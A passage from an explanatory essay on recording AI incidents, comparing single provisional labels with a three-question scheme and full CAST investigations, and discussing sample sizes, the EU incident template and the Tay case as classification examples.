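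Finally, there would be too few incidents to study most combinations of answers. The scheme has 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 combinations, so a sample of 300 incidents would average three per combination, compared with 75 per label if there were four labels. Researchers could report each question separately or combine two of them, but they could say very little about, for example, attacks that exploited a misspecification when staff had no way to stop the system. With 46 factors, the average number of incidents per combination would be much lower.

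### Which purposes favour which record

A company that has just received a report needs one provisional label, because somebody has to start work before anyone knows the full cause. The European Commission's template for serious incidents is similar. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it initially covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definite root causes for the final report.

A small number of fields also works better for large counts based on news stories, since the stories rarely give enough detail to fill in more. Anyone who publishes such counts should state the rule for choosing a category when an incident fits more than one.

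The three questions work better for engineers deciding what to repair and for researchers testing whether the four categories fit, because both need to know when an incident had several causes. For the most serious incidents, a full CAST investigation is probably worth the effort, especially if it can reveal why an organisation stopped checking its assumptions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that a developer who has already used STPA could start such an investigation quickly, because both methods use the same kind of model of who controls what.

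An organisation can do both by giving each report one label on arrival and answering the three questions after the postmortem. If it later needs a single label for its statistics, it can derive one from the answers with a published rule. It can't work out the answers from the label, because a record labelled only "attack" omits the fact that Tay was built to learn from strangers.
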